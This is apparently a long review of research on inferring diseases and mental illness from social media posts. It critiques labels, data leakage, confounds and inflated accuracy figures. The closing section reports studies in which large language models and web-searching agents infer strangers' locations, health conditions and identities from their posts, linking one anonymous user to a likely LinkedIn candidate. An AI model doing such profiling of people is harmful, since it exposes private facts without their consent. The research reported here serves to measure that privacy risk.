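The most widely reported finding concerns a topic containing the words "god", "family" and "pray". The quarter of patients who used it most were 15 times as likely to have diabetes as the quarter who used it least. *Facebook a new source for medical diagnostics* (2019), an article in the employee-benefits trade publication BenefitsPRO, opened with that figure.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.16 to infinity. The researchers calculated it by drawing 10,000 random samples from their own patients and recalculating the ratio in each one. The ratio was infinite whenever a sample had no patient with diabetes in the bottom quarter, because the calculation then divided by zero. An infinite upper limit means this happened in at least 2.5% of the samples, which is likely only if the original bottom quarter, about 250 people, included no more than three with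 diabetes.

There were 49 patients with diabetes, so a ratio of 15 most likely means that one was in the bottom quarter and 15 were in the top, or two and 30. One more diabetes case among the people who rarely mentioned God would have cut the ratio to 7.5 or 10, respectively. Either way, at least 88% of the heaviest users of religious words did not have diabetes.

The ratio of 15 is probably too high for two further reasons. First, it comes from a raw comparison that does not adjust for age, and older patients may both write more about God and have more diabetes. Age is not the whole explanation, because the topic still predicted diabetes after the researchers controlled for age, sex and race. Second, the researchers had 4,200 possible pairings of 200 topics with 21 groups of diagnoses, and the strongest links among so many tend to be partly due to chance. The researchers mention that the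 link may be specific to their patients, and it would be unwise to expect it in, say, a secular suburb or a country with a different religion.

### Depression before the diagnosis

Eichstaedt and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.69 using only posts that patients wrote before the first depression code appeared in their records. They cut off the posts of the matched patients without depression at the same date. The sample had 683 people, 114 of them with depression.

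To see how early the signal appears, the researchers divided the posts into six-month windows. Only 307 people, 56 of them with depression, had written at least 20 words in every window, so this analysis was limited to them. Posts from the last six months before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72, and posts from three to nine months before it gave 0.62, a real but faint early signal. Others often repeat the 0.72. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, for example, gives it for the full 683 patients. With 56 cases the sampling error is about 0.08 either way, so there is no good reason to prefer 0.72 to 0.69.

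The patients who later received a depression diagnosis wrote more about tears and pain, and used "I", "me" and "my" more. But the topic most strongly linked to a diagnosis contained "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that people with depression visit emergency departments more often than others. People who see doctors often also have more chances to receive a depression code, so the model may partly be detecting contact with hospitals.

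They also write that the model performs about as well as screening questionnaires. The comparison uses another team's study of 1,551 older adults, which checked how well questionnaires agreed with Medicare billing records. Questionnaires do badly on that test partly because doctors miss many cases of depression, and a questionnaire that finds a missed case is counted as wrong. So the model matches questionnaires at predicting recorded diagnoses, but it could still be worse at finding people who are depressed.

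If a patient will cooperate, asking works much better than reading old posts. In *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, people answered a direct question about their mood in their own words. A language model's scores for those answers correlated with standard questionnaires at 0.60 to 0.79 in 145 new participants. The same paper cites a correlation of 0.39 for an earlier model of depression based on Facebook updates.

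Eichstaedt and colleagues' result does not independently confirm Merchant and colleagues' finding on depression, because both teams drew on the same project. Both papers give a total of 949,530 status updates.

### Heart risk and hospital visits

The Pennsylvania group then studied outcomes that a health service might want to plan for. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Using Social Media Data* (Andy, Guntuku and colleagues, 2021) analysed posts by 181 patients aged 40 to 79 whose records contained a ten-year risk score for heart attack and stroke. The predictions separated patients with a risk of 10% or more from the others with an AUC of 0.69. The correlation between predicted and recorded scores was 0.26, which means both scores fall on the same side of the average for about 58% of people.

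The researchers predicted a calculated risk score and did not check which patients later had a heart attack. Doctors compute the score from facts such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, so anyone with those facts can compute it directly. The age-only baseline is also hard to believe. Age affects the score more than any other factor, yet the researchers report AUCs between 0.45 and 0.59 for age alone, which is close to guessing. Either the sample was too small or the age model was poorly built, so the apparent advantage of language over age means little until someone repeats the test.

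Guntuku, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits*, avoided the problem of comparing different kinds of people by comparing each patient with himself or herself. For 419 patients with an emergency visit and 167 with a hospital admission, they measured how the person's language changed over the two and a half months before the visit and over the same length of time before a random date. A model then told the two periods apart with an AUC of 0.64 for emergency visits and 0.70 for admissions. Age, sex and race cannot explain these results, because they are the same in both periods.

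Before a hospital admission, patients wrote more about appointments, waiting rooms and babies. One posted about fasting for a hysterectomy the next day. Some of the signal therefore comes from events the hospital already knew about, although 117 of the 167 admitted patients came through the emergency department. A health service could make better use of a post like the one from a patient with heart failure who wrote, a day before being admitted, that they could not sleep lying down.

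The test also used equal numbers of periods with and without an emergency visit. Americans make about 137 million emergency visits a year, or roughly 3.5 a month for every 100 people. At that base rate, if a model with an AUC of 0.64 wrongly flagged 10% of months without a visit, only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Every patient in the study had written more than 20 posts in each month, so the study doesn't show that the model works for people who post only occasionally.

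### Later studies of psychiatric patients

Later work with confirmed diagnoses has come mostly from psychiatry. (Research on other illnesses lags behind. A 2025 study of Parkinson's disease, *Evaluation of Facebook as a Longitudinal Data Source for Parkinson’s Disease Insights*, covered 29 patients and had no proper control group.) At Zucker Hillside Hospital in New York, Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues collected 3.4 million Facebook messages and 142,390 images from 223 people for *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (2020). Seventy-nine had schizophrenia or a related disorder, 74 had a mood disorder such as major depression, and 70 were healthy volunteers. The messages came from private conversations, which few other researchers have been able to use.

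Using data from the 18 months before a patient's first psychiatric admission, the models distinguished healthy volunteers from patients with mood disorders with an AUC of 0.77, and from patients with schizophrenia with an AUC of 0.76. More than a year before admission, these AUCs were still about 0.7. The models distinguished the two patient groups from each other with an AUC of 0.72.

Differences in the share of men could explain two of these three results. Two thirds of the patients with schizophrenia were men, compared with 29% of the healthy volunteers and 27% of the patients with mood disorders. A rule that guessed "schizophrenia" for every man would reach an AUC of 0.69 against the volunteers and 0.70 against the other patients. Since online behaviour can reveal a person's sex (the AUC from Likes was 0.93), the models may also have relied on sex. Birnbaum and colleagues looked for links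 between sex and language within the schizophrenia group and found none, but with 79 people they could have missed substantial links. The comparison between patients with mood disorders and volunteers is more reliable, because the two groups had nearly the same share of men.

*Cross-Platform Detection of Psychiatric Hospitalization via Social Media Data* (Nguyen, Lu and colleagues, 2022), another study involving the same hospital, has the same imbalance. It compared 141 patients with schizophrenia and related disorders with 127 healthy people, using posts from the six months before an admission. The average AUC was 0.75 when the model was trained and tested on the same platform, but 0.53, close to guessing, when it was trained on one platform, such as Facebook, and tested on another, such as Instagram. Even the 0.75 is probably too high, because the researchers decided how many of the 613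 measurements to keep by looking at results on the test data, a form of data leakage. Only seven of the patients had usable Twitter data.

These tests were also easier than real screening would be, because both studies compared people ill enough to go to hospital with people whom researchers had screened for good mental health. Most people a clinic or company would screen fall between these two groups.

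### Black and White users

About 70% of the patients in the two main Pennsylvania studies were Black, and the headline AUCs combine all patients. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, looked at Black and White Americans separately. They recruited 868 Facebook users through a survey company, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender. They measured depression severity with a validated questionnaire, not medical records. They trained one model on each group and tested both models on both groups. The table shows the correlations between predicted and reported severity.

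| Model trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

At a correlation of 0.39, about 63% of people with an above-average prediction are above average. At 0.13, it is 54%. A more modern language model did no better. Having too few people from one group in the training data, the usual explanation for such a gap, cannot fully explain this one, because training on Black users did not improve predictions for Black users.

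Frequent use of "I" is one of the best-established signs of depression in research on language, but it was linked to more severe depression only among White users, although Black users said "I" more often overall. The use of "me" and five of 23 negative topics, including worthlessness and self-criticism, were also linked to severity only among White users.

Rai told Penn Today, the university's news site, that the model might need more data from Black users, or that Black people might avoid showing depression on social media because of stigma. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, favors an explanation similar to the second. He argues that public posts are a bad place to look for signs of depression because people who face prejudice have good reason to discuss mental illness only in private. A study of private messages could test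 this if it reported results by race.

Eichstaedt and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with this. They got an AUC of 0.69 in a sample that was 70% Black, and "I" was among their strongest markers. The amount of text may have helped, since even patients without depression had a median of more than 6,800 words. Their label also came from medical records rather than a mood questionnaire. If the model partly detects who goes to hospital, it could predict that label for Black patients without detecting their mood, and it would then do worse against a questionnaire. Settling the question would require testing both labels on the same people.

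### What a diagnosis code records

Diagnosis codes are an imperfect record of who is ill. Eichstaedt and colleagues acknowledge that a depression code may reflect an old episode the patient mentioned in passing. People who are ill but never see a doctor have no code, so they count as healthy. To keep doubtful cases out of the comparison group, the same team removed 36 people who had no depression code but were taking antidepressants.

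*Misleading Results in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Predictive Models Using Electronic Health Record* (Crow, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used no social media data, compared the medical records of 1,343 American veterans with the results of structured diagnostic interviews for post-traumatic stress disorder. The two disagreed for 27% of the veterans. The researchers then trained models to predict each diagnosis from the same information, mostly counts of clinic visits and prescriptions. The AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 for the diagnosis in the record and 0.71 to 0.76 for the diagnosis from the interview. Veterans with more visits had more chances to have the diagnosis recorded, which made the models predicting the recorded diagnosis look more accurate than they were.

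The effect should be weaker for posts because they come from outside the medical record, and errors in the record can also make a good model look worse. But the effect could still occur with posts, since hospital-related words predicted depression.

Small choices about diagnosis codes and samples also change the labels. Smith, Crutchley and colleagues (2017), in *Variations in Facebook Posting Patterns Across Validated Patient Health Conditions*, counted 66 people with diabetes among 695 patients. Merchant and colleagues drew on the same recruitment effort over a longer period but counted only 49 among 999. Either their 500-word minimum removed many people with diabetes or the two teams grouped the codes differently. Smith and colleagues also found that patients with a history of depression averaged 38 posts in six months, compared with 22 for other patients, so a minimum word count keeps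 a larger share of patients with depression.

These studies included few of the patients they approached. Eichstaedt and colleagues approached 11,224 emergency patients and analyzed 683 of them, about 6%. Those analyzed had an average age of 30, and 77% were women. Of the 176 people with a depression code in their medical records, 49 had written nothing on Facebook before they received it.

None of these studies tested people who were applying for insurance. Life insurance applicants are often older than these patients, and few are emergency department patients. They would also have a reason to clean up their posts if they knew an insurer might read them, whereas the Pennsylvania patients wrote theirs years before anyone asked to see them. An insurer usually already knows an applicant's age, weight and smoking habits, and the published models were never compared with predictions based on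 all three.

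## Why many early results fail on new people and with sounder labels

Few researchers can get hospital records, so most use proxy labels taken from the social network itself. A researcher can search Twitter for people who wrote "I have been diagnosed with schizophrenia", download all their tweets, and have several hundred cases without speaking to a patient. Many of the highest scores in the field come from models trained this way. These scores often drop sharply when someone tests the models on people whose illness a clinician or a validated questionnaire has confirmed.

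### Three proxies for schizophrenia

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*. Several of them had built models on proxy labels before, so they were partly checking their own methods. They collected tweets from 2014 and labelled the users in three ways. The loosest label, affiliation, counted anyone who followed the account of the Schizophrenia and Related Disorders Alliance of America, a support organisation, as having schizophrenia. A stricter label required a tweet reporting the user's own diagnosis. For the strictest, two psychiatrists read such tweets with the ten posts before and the ten after, and kept the 153 of 635 users whose reports looked genuine.

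The comparison users were random people on Twitter with similar numbers of posts and followers, excluding anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia. The researchers described each person with 550 numbers, 500 for common words and phrases and 50 for scores from psychologists' word lists, and trained one model for each label.

They then studied 88 patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia or a similar disorder in structured interviews, and 55 healthy volunteers. They trained a fourth model on 80% of this group and tested all four models on the other 29 people, 20 patients and nine volunteers.

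| Source of the label | People with the label in training | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the 29 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a schizophrenia charity | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Reports a diagnosis in a tweet | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Reports a diagnosis that psychiatrists found credible | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model that scored best in cross-validation scored worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 was much worse than guessing, since the healthy volunteer got the higher score in 80% of patient-volunteer pairs. The affiliation model flagged two of the 20 patients and five of the nine volunteers.

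The weights in the model explain why. "Mental health", "help", "illness", "suicide" and "stigma" all counted strongly towards schizophrenia. A charity's followers can include therapists, campaigners and relatives as well as patients, and many of them write about mental health as a cause to support. The patients in the test rarely wrote about it that way. The model flagged one healthy volunteer for remarks such as asking whether somebody was bad for their mental health. It missed a patient who swore a lot, because swearing was more common among the comparison users on Twitter. Even the model based on the psychiatrists' judgement missed a patient who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies.

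The test included only 29 people, so the usual formula for sampling error gives a range of about 0.28 to 0.74 for the 0.51 and about 0.67 to 0.97 for the 0.82. These ranges overlap slightly, so the study can't establish how much worse the best proxy is than a clinical diagnosis. The 0.20 is below 0.5 even allowing for sampling error.

The other weakness is that 99% of the patients' and volunteers' posts came from Facebook, while the three proxy models were built entirely on tweets. Those models were therefore tested on a new platform as well as new people, while the model trained on patients was tested on neither. Ernala and colleagues compared the language on the two platforms using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. They got 0.98 for the patients and 0.84 for the volunteers and treated the platforms as equivalent. Yet in a similar calculation they took a score of 0.907 between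 the charity's followers and the patients as evidence of a real gap. The change of platform therefore probably caused some of the collapse, but we can't tell from the study how much.

The 0.82 may also be too high. In later studies involving the same hospital, men made up a far larger share of the patients than of the volunteers. If this sample was similar, part of the model's score may have come from recognising men.

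Self-reported diagnoses can also go out of date. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that researchers apply a single disclosure to posts from a period of any length, without checking how this affects their models. Someone who tweeted about a depression diagnosis in 2014 may have been well by 2016, but the dataset can still label their 2016 posts as written by a depressed person.

### When the posts supply the label

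Changing the label for the same people on the same platform gives a cleaner comparison. Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues did this in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (2022). They recruited 1,006 Twitter users, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, who filled in validated questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health and agreed to share a year of their Twitter activity.

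The researchers first labelled people as depressed if they had used depression-related keywords in their tweets. A model trained on these labels was right for 83.6% of people, with an AUC of 0.83. When the researchers instead labelled the same people by whether their questionnaire score passed the usual cut-off for depression, accuracy fell to 57% and the AUC to 0.57.

The higher figure is circular because the model is detecting the same tweets about depression that were used to assign the label. Deleting the keywords before training would help only a little, since people who use them probably also write about therapy, medication or awareness campaigns. Only half of the people who had used the keywords reached the questionnaire's cut-off.

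The model trained on the questionnaire flagged 52% of the depressed people and 37% of the others. In a group where 20% of people are depressed, a flag would raise the chance that a person is depressed only to 26%.

Predictions of symptom severity were no better. Among people held out of training, predicted and true depression scores had a correlation of 0.16, so the predictions explained 2.5% of the variance. About 55% of people with an above-average prediction would really be above average. Age and gender alone did slightly better than the text. A model with age, gender and text explained 4.5% of the variance, against 3.9% when the researchers scrambled the text, so a year of Twitter activity added about 0.6 percentage points to what age and gender explained.

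The depression model also predicted generalised anxiety (r = 0.21) better than it predicted depression, and it did just as well for social anxiety. This makes sense, because people who have one of these conditions often have the others. Kelley and colleagues found a similar overlap in individual words. Using "I" and "me" a lot is supposed to be typical of depression, but their procedure chose these words more often for models of anxiety and eating disorders. Such a model is closer to a weak measure of general distress than a measure of depression.

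The 2.5% may be low for social media as a whole. The researchers used only one set of word lists, which misses slang and context. R² was 4.3% for the quarter of users with the most tweets. Other studies have had better results with Facebook posts, such as the 0.31 for depression in *Head versus heart*. The questionnaire score also describes the past few weeks, while the text covered a year. None of this justifies the 83.6%, which came from the same people and the same tweets.

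An influential early study led by Munmun De Choudhury also used questionnaires and classified 68% of its users correctly. When Kelley and colleagues limited their sample to the same number of people, 476, their best model reached 59%. They suggest the earlier study may have scored higher because it had about 4,500 posts per person, compared with about 1,100 in theirs, and because it tested its model by cross-validation on the entire dataset. They think this makes a model look more accurate than testing it on an untouched group does.

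Circular labels also leave out the people a screening programme would most want to find. Someone who announces a diagnosis on Twitter isn't hiding it and has usually seen a doctor already. A model trained on such people has no labelled examples of people who are ill and tell nobody. The studies of sexual orientation likewise left out people who kept theirs private.

### A new platform or a new year

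In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) tested how well depression models trained on one social network work on another. They found a "substantial loss" of accuracy. They also found confounding factors, which are differences between the depressed and healthy groups that have nothing to do with the illness, and which can lead researchers to overestimate how well their models work. For example, if the depressed users come from a support forum and the healthy ones from all over the site, a model can do well by recognising the forum.

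Nguyen and colleagues' models of psychiatric hospitalisation, described earlier, also did little better than guessing when tested on another platform. In 2026, *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* reported an AUC of 0.962 on 19,800 posts and comments from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook combined, but a consistent drop when the training and test data came from different platforms.

Part of the reason is that people write differently on different platforms. Long, brooding posts may signal depression on Reddit, but they hardly exist on Twitter, where a tweet has room for only a sentence or two. *AI in the Wild* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 67 studies of depression, found only five that had tested a model on another platform. It estimates the average loss at 42.5 points of correlation, but that number is best ignored because one of the three papers cited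 for it is about identifying types of cell.

Language on a single platform also changes over time. *The Problem of Semantic Shift* (2022) describes early attempts to measure the pandemic's effect on mental health. One team applied a depression model to Reddit users in general and estimated that depression had risen by more than 50%, which conflicted with another analysis, of Reddit's mental health forums. Words such as "isolation" or "anxious" probably meant something different in April 2020 than they had when the training data was collected, and a model with fixed weights can't adjust for that.

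### Recognising the person instead of the mood

Some researchers want to track a person's mood from day to day, for instance to warn of a relapse. Their studies collect many questionnaires from few people, which makes a particular kind of data leakage more likely. Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues (*Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?*, 2018) reran several published designs, including one from an earlier paper by Tsakalidis. One of their datasets held the social media posts and private messages of 27 people, who completed a total of 2,368 mood questionnaires. The other held phone data and stress ratings from 44 students.

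A common study design pools everyone's days of data and splits them at random into training and test sets. If Anna's Monday, Wednesday and Friday are in the training set and her Tuesday is in the test set, a model can recognise her by her vocabulary and predict her usual mood without using anything specific to Tuesday.

Tsakalidis and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a model using only a code that identified each person. It explained 50% to 66% of the variance in the three mood scores, compared with 25% to 48% for models that used the text.

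They also tested the text models on people who were not in the training data. R² ranged from −1.09 to −4.66. An R² of −4.66 means that the squared errors were almost six times as large as those from always guessing the person's own average. This is a strict comparison, because nobody knows a stranger's average in advance, but a service that signs up a new customer also has to make predictions without knowing that average.

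Another published design used data from the previous 14 days to predict whether a person's score on a given day would be unusually high. Neighbouring days share 13 of those 14 days, so when one is in the training data and the next is in the test data, the model has nearly the same inputs for both. The scores were also averaged over two weeks, so neighbouring days have similar scores. Tsakalidis and colleagues demonstrated the problem by replacing the real input data with random numbers. For positive mood, the model found 64% of the unusual days with either set of inputs, and with the random numbers it wrongly flagged 5% of the other days. It could still match a test day to neighbouring training days because they shared most of their random numbers.

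In a third design, researchers kept the 30% of questionnaires with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest, and trained a model to tell them apart. When they trained and tested it on the same person, accuracy averaged 81%. But many participants were nearly always in the same group, because some people are generally more cheerful than others. When Tsakalidis and colleagues defined high and low by each person's own range, accuracy fell to between 52% and 55%.

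They caution that having the same person's data in both the training and test sets inflates accuracy more in some datasets than in others. It is easier to recognise one of 27 people from their messages than one of several hundred from their phone's motion sensor. The remedy is to keep all of each person's data in one set or the other, and the only drawback is a lower score.

### Small samples, tidy groups and published winners

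The remaining problems are statistical and can affect a study even when its labels are sound. Ernala and colleagues trained their patient model on 114 people, each described by 550 numbers. In a study of the same size where all 550 numbers were random, about 27 would still differ between the ill and healthy groups at the usual 5% significance level. A score that added up those 27 would separate the same 114 people with an AUC of about 0.95, but its AUC on anyone else would be 0.5.

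Cross-validation exposes this, provided that the researcher picks the 27 afresh from each training part, as Merchant and colleagues did with their words. (There is no sign of this in Ernala and colleagues' patient model, which did at least as well on the held-back people as in cross-validation.)

A test group with a higher share of ill people than the general population also inflates the share of flags that are correct. Ernala and colleagues' patient model flagged 15 people, 14 of whom were patients, for a positive predictive value of 93%. But 20 of the 29 people tested were patients. If 1% of a population had schizophrenia, and the model still found 70% of the patients and wrongly flagged one in nine healthy people, about 6% of the people it flagged would have the illness.

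Researchers can also make a task easier by leaving out people who are hard to classify. Ernala and colleagues excluded Twitter users who had mentioned schizophrenia from their comparison groups, which removed the nurses, students and worried parents whom a real system would have to tell apart from patients. The studies of political views that dropped centrists made their task easier in the same way.

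Selective publication makes results look better across studies than they really are. If 20 teams each tested a worthless model on 29 people split as above, their AUCs would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, and the best of the 20 would on average reach 0.72. If only that team published, readers would see one promising result and none of the failures. It is hard to know how often this happens, because the failures go unpublished.

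The same selection happens within a single paper when a team tries many models and reports the best one in the abstract. The first meta-analysis of depression models covered work up to 2023 and found an average correlation of 0.63, but according to Tang and colleagues, it used only the best system from each study. An untouched test group protects against this if the team chooses its best model before looking at the test results.

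### Whether practice has improved

In *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 studies published after 2010, mostly on depression. Thirteen (27.7%) properly tuned all the models they compared, searching for good settings instead of accepting the software's defaults. Eight (17%) did not adequately separate training data from test data or did not explain how they had done it. Nearly two thirds of the studies used Twitter, and about 80% found their participants or posts through convenience sampling or keyword searches.

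The second failing, testing a model on the data it was trained on, is more serious because it makes the score too high. Poor tuning mainly makes comparisons between models unfair, since the most carefully tuned model tends to score best, and it may well leave the other models' scores too low. Still, most researchers tested their models reasonably by these standards. Of the 47 studies, 39 split their data or used cross-validation, and about three quarters used measures that suit groups of unequal size.

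*Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* (He, He and Liu, 2026) reviewed 136 journal articles published from 2021 onwards, all after Ernala and colleagues' warning. Of these, 104 (76.5%) used proxy labels such as forum membership, hashtags or users' descriptions of themselves. In another 19, people checked or corrected labels that a program had assigned. Seven used questionnaires, and six used clinical or service records.

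He and colleagues conclude that the field mostly detects proxy signals of risk in what people write, not clinical disorders. They write that even a strong score mainly reflects how easy the proxy groups are to separate on a particular platform. That fairly describes the 83.6% in Kelley and colleagues' study, and probably most of the accuracy figures above 90% in this literature.

Labelling has not improved much with newer technology. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 papers from 2019 to 2024 that used large language models, mostly older ones such as Google's BERT. Two thirds of the papers used social media or forum posts. In 137 papers (68.2%), the researchers used their own labelling methods, such as keywords, or didn't say where their labels came from. Clinicians supplied labels in only 17.

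In Bleuze and colleagues' review, 122 of the 201 papers do not state how many people are in their data. Even if a paper gives the number of posts, a thousand posts could come from a thousand people or from ten. A reader then cannot tell whether the same person's posts are in both the training and the test data, the mistake that let labels identifying each person predict better than the text in Tsakalidis and colleagues' experiment. Bleuze and colleagues also found no paper that described a rigorous validation in a clinic, and they know of no system among the 201 that is in routine care.

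Reported scores have meanwhile gone up. Tang and colleagues calculate an average correlation of about 0.80 for studies published since 2022, and 0.83 for eight papers from 2024. They say that this explains roughly two thirds of the variance. But 79% of the studies classified single posts, and more than three quarters of the labels came from mood tags that people assigned to posts by hand or with some help from software. The model works from the same post as the person who tagged it, so the high correlations show that models have become good at matching readers' judgments of whether a post sounds depressed.

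The averages are far lower when the task is to judge a person:

| What the model had to do | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Say whether a post is depressed | 0.75 |
| Say whether a user is depressed | 0.53 |
| Estimate how severe a user's depression is | 0.25 |

At a correlation of 0.25, which is in line with what questionnaire studies have found for Facebook, about 58% of people with an above-average prediction really are above average. This percentage is the number in the table closest to what a doctor would want to know.

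Tang and colleagues also report that models trained on questionnaires or clinical assessments did worse than models trained on readers' tags. That would fit Kelley and colleagues' result, but the claim needs checking because Tang and colleagues' test statistic (t = −0.12) is much too small for the significance level they report. Only 27.4% of the results they collected had enough detail to convert to a common measure.

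Limited access to data may slow improvement. *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (2025) notes that Twitter and Reddit, the main sources, have changed their terms and restricted automated downloads, which makes new data harder and more expensive to collect. This gives researchers a reason to reuse old collections. One popular collection began with 892 Reddit users, 137 of them labelled depressed because they had written that a doctor had diagnosed them. Research competitions used it in 2017, 2018 and 2022, with additions along the way, and its labels have the weakness that Ernala and colleagues described.

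### The case for carrying on

Most of the critics in this section work in the field and want to repair it. Ernala and colleagues say they don't mean to dismiss social media data, and they quote an earlier paper by Inkster and colleagues, which held that the debate should be about "how best to utilize this technology to promote positive change". Ernala and colleagues' main evidence that the data can be useful is in the bottom row of their table, where a model trained on labels from clinicians still found a signal in people it had not been trained on. The Pennsylvania studies, which took their labels from medical records, support the same conclusion. Their AUCs are lower than those from studies that used proxy labels, but much more believable.

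Ernala and colleagues also suggest uses for proxies that don't require them to be accurate. Researchers could invite people who tweet about a diagnosis to join a clinical study, even though such tweets are poor labels. People can also donate their data along with facts about their health, as they do in OurDataHelps, a suicide prevention research programme.

Some fixes have worked in tests. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* restricted its models to looking for the symptoms listed in the PHQ-9, a short questionnaire doctors use to screen for depression. A standard model can pick up any word that happens to separate the groups, such as the name of a forum. The symptom-based models generalized substantially better from one of three social media datasets to another. This helps with the change of platform, but it doesn't prove that the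 people the models identify are depressed, because all the test data came from social media.

Kelley and colleagues defend weak results by pointing out that small effects are normal in research on mental health. Difficult childhood experiences are a well-established risk factor, yet they predict mental health problems at 18 with an AUC of only 0.58. A large analysis of brain scans found no reliable correlation with psychiatric symptoms above 0.16, the same figure as for the tweets. Weak predictors can still matter, and researchers have good reason to combine posts with other sources of information. But a correlation of 0.16 is too weak to diagnose a patient, whether it comes from brain scans or tweets.

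He and colleagues would use the models to follow trends in whole populations without judging any individual. Errors about individuals matter less for this purpose, provided that the error rates stay constant. If a model wrongly flags 10% of healthy people every month, a rise from 14% to 16% in the share of all people flagged may still reflect a real change. But the conflicting estimates for Reddit in 2020 came from this kind of month-to-month tracking, when people's writing was changing along with their mood. A health department relying on such a trend would have to check it regularly against a survey.

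People who built some of the earliest models raise one of the critics' questions too. In *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), they write that their work left open how valid the models are clinically and in the real world, and how anyone could guarantee that validity.

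## Tests of large language models on people's posts and messages

For each trait, researchers had to train the models described so far on hundreds or thousands of labelled people. A large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, doesn't need this step. Anyone can give it a stranger's posts, ask where the writer lives or whether they are depressed, and get an answer with reasons. This also avoids training on the proxy labels that spoiled many older models. But researchers still need sound labels to check the answers, and the newer studies got theirs from very different sources.

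### Reading facts out of Reddit comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad test of this kind of profiling. The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 public profiles on Reddit, a site where people post in topic forums under made-up names. They then tested how well nine language models could infer each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth, but did not test for health conditions.

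In one example, written to resemble the real comments, a user complains about waiting at a "nasty intersection" for a "hook turn". GPT-4, the best of the nine models, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and least accurate on income (63%). Staab and colleagues estimate that the model cost a hundredth as much as human profilers and took less than a hundredth of the time.

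The researchers labeled the profiles themselves, spending about 112 hours reading the comments, and kept the 1,066 labels they were at least fairly sure of. That is about two per person, or a quarter of the 4,160 possible if every profile had revealed all eight attributes. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader about facts the reader could find. It doesn't measure accuracy for people whose comments don't reveal these facts, and if the reader misjudged someone, a model that made the same mistake would count as correct. The 95.2% is also inflated because about a quarter of the labels are for sex, where three guesses cover every option.

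Even so, when Staab and colleagues removed place names, dates, organisations and similar details with a commercial anonymisation tool, GPT-4 still got the location right 55% of the time, compared with 86% before. The tool left local slang and references to local customs in the text.

### Agents that collect the posts themselves

Newer systems use agents, which are language models that can carry out several steps and use tools such as web search. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with four parts, which plan the work, download a user's posts, extract personal details, and remove duplicates and contradictions. On 220 Twitter accounts with names and places masked, between 82% and 91% of the inferred details were right, depending on the language model and the type of user. With GPT-4, a profile cost about $0.59 and took 30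 seconds, compared with about an hour for a person.

The account holders were public figures, academics and doctoral students. For the academics and students, the researchers checked the details against personal homepages. For the public figures, they used another copy of GPT-4 to check whether the profile matched what its training data contained about the person. This is a weaker check because both copies may make the same errors.

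The same system produced an average of 86 details, including health conditions and family troubles, for each of 250 very active Reddit users. Two of the researchers reviewed 1,000 of these details and agreed with every one that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. But they had no record of the true answers, so their agreement shows only that the posts supported the details, not that the users had the conditions.

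Linking a health condition to a made-up username does less harm than linking it to a real name. Du and colleagues took the ten users whose profiles seemed easiest to identify and searched LinkedIn, a professional networking site, for people who matched. They found fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender narrowed the search to a single candidate. The researchers did not contact the users, so the match is unconfirmed. Across the whole sample, users who revealed more sensitive information tended to reveal less that could identify them.

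Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, started with a name and an employer instead of a username. Their agent searches the web, reads pages and images, and uses each new fact to choose its next search. They first tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found an average of 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, in about 21 minutes and for less than $3. Human investigators took about 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all correct.

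They then ran the agent, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations, who checked the results. It found about 68 valid facts per person in six minutes, with 92% accuracy. This is the best evidence from the profiling studies because the volunteers knew whether the results were correct.

| Test | Starting point | Who judged the answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
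| Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 | Reddit comments | Researchers reading the same comments | 85.5% |
| Du and colleagues, six models | Tweets | Researchers using homepages, or GPT-4 | 82% to 91% |
| Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Name and employer | Researchers | 93% |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Volunteers' public information | The volunteers | 92% |

From one volunteer's posts, the agent inferred a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. It used posts from cafés near a workplace in one city, regular weekend posts from the other, and visits to expensive restaurants in both. The volunteer confirmed the inferences and was shocked, because no single post contained this information.

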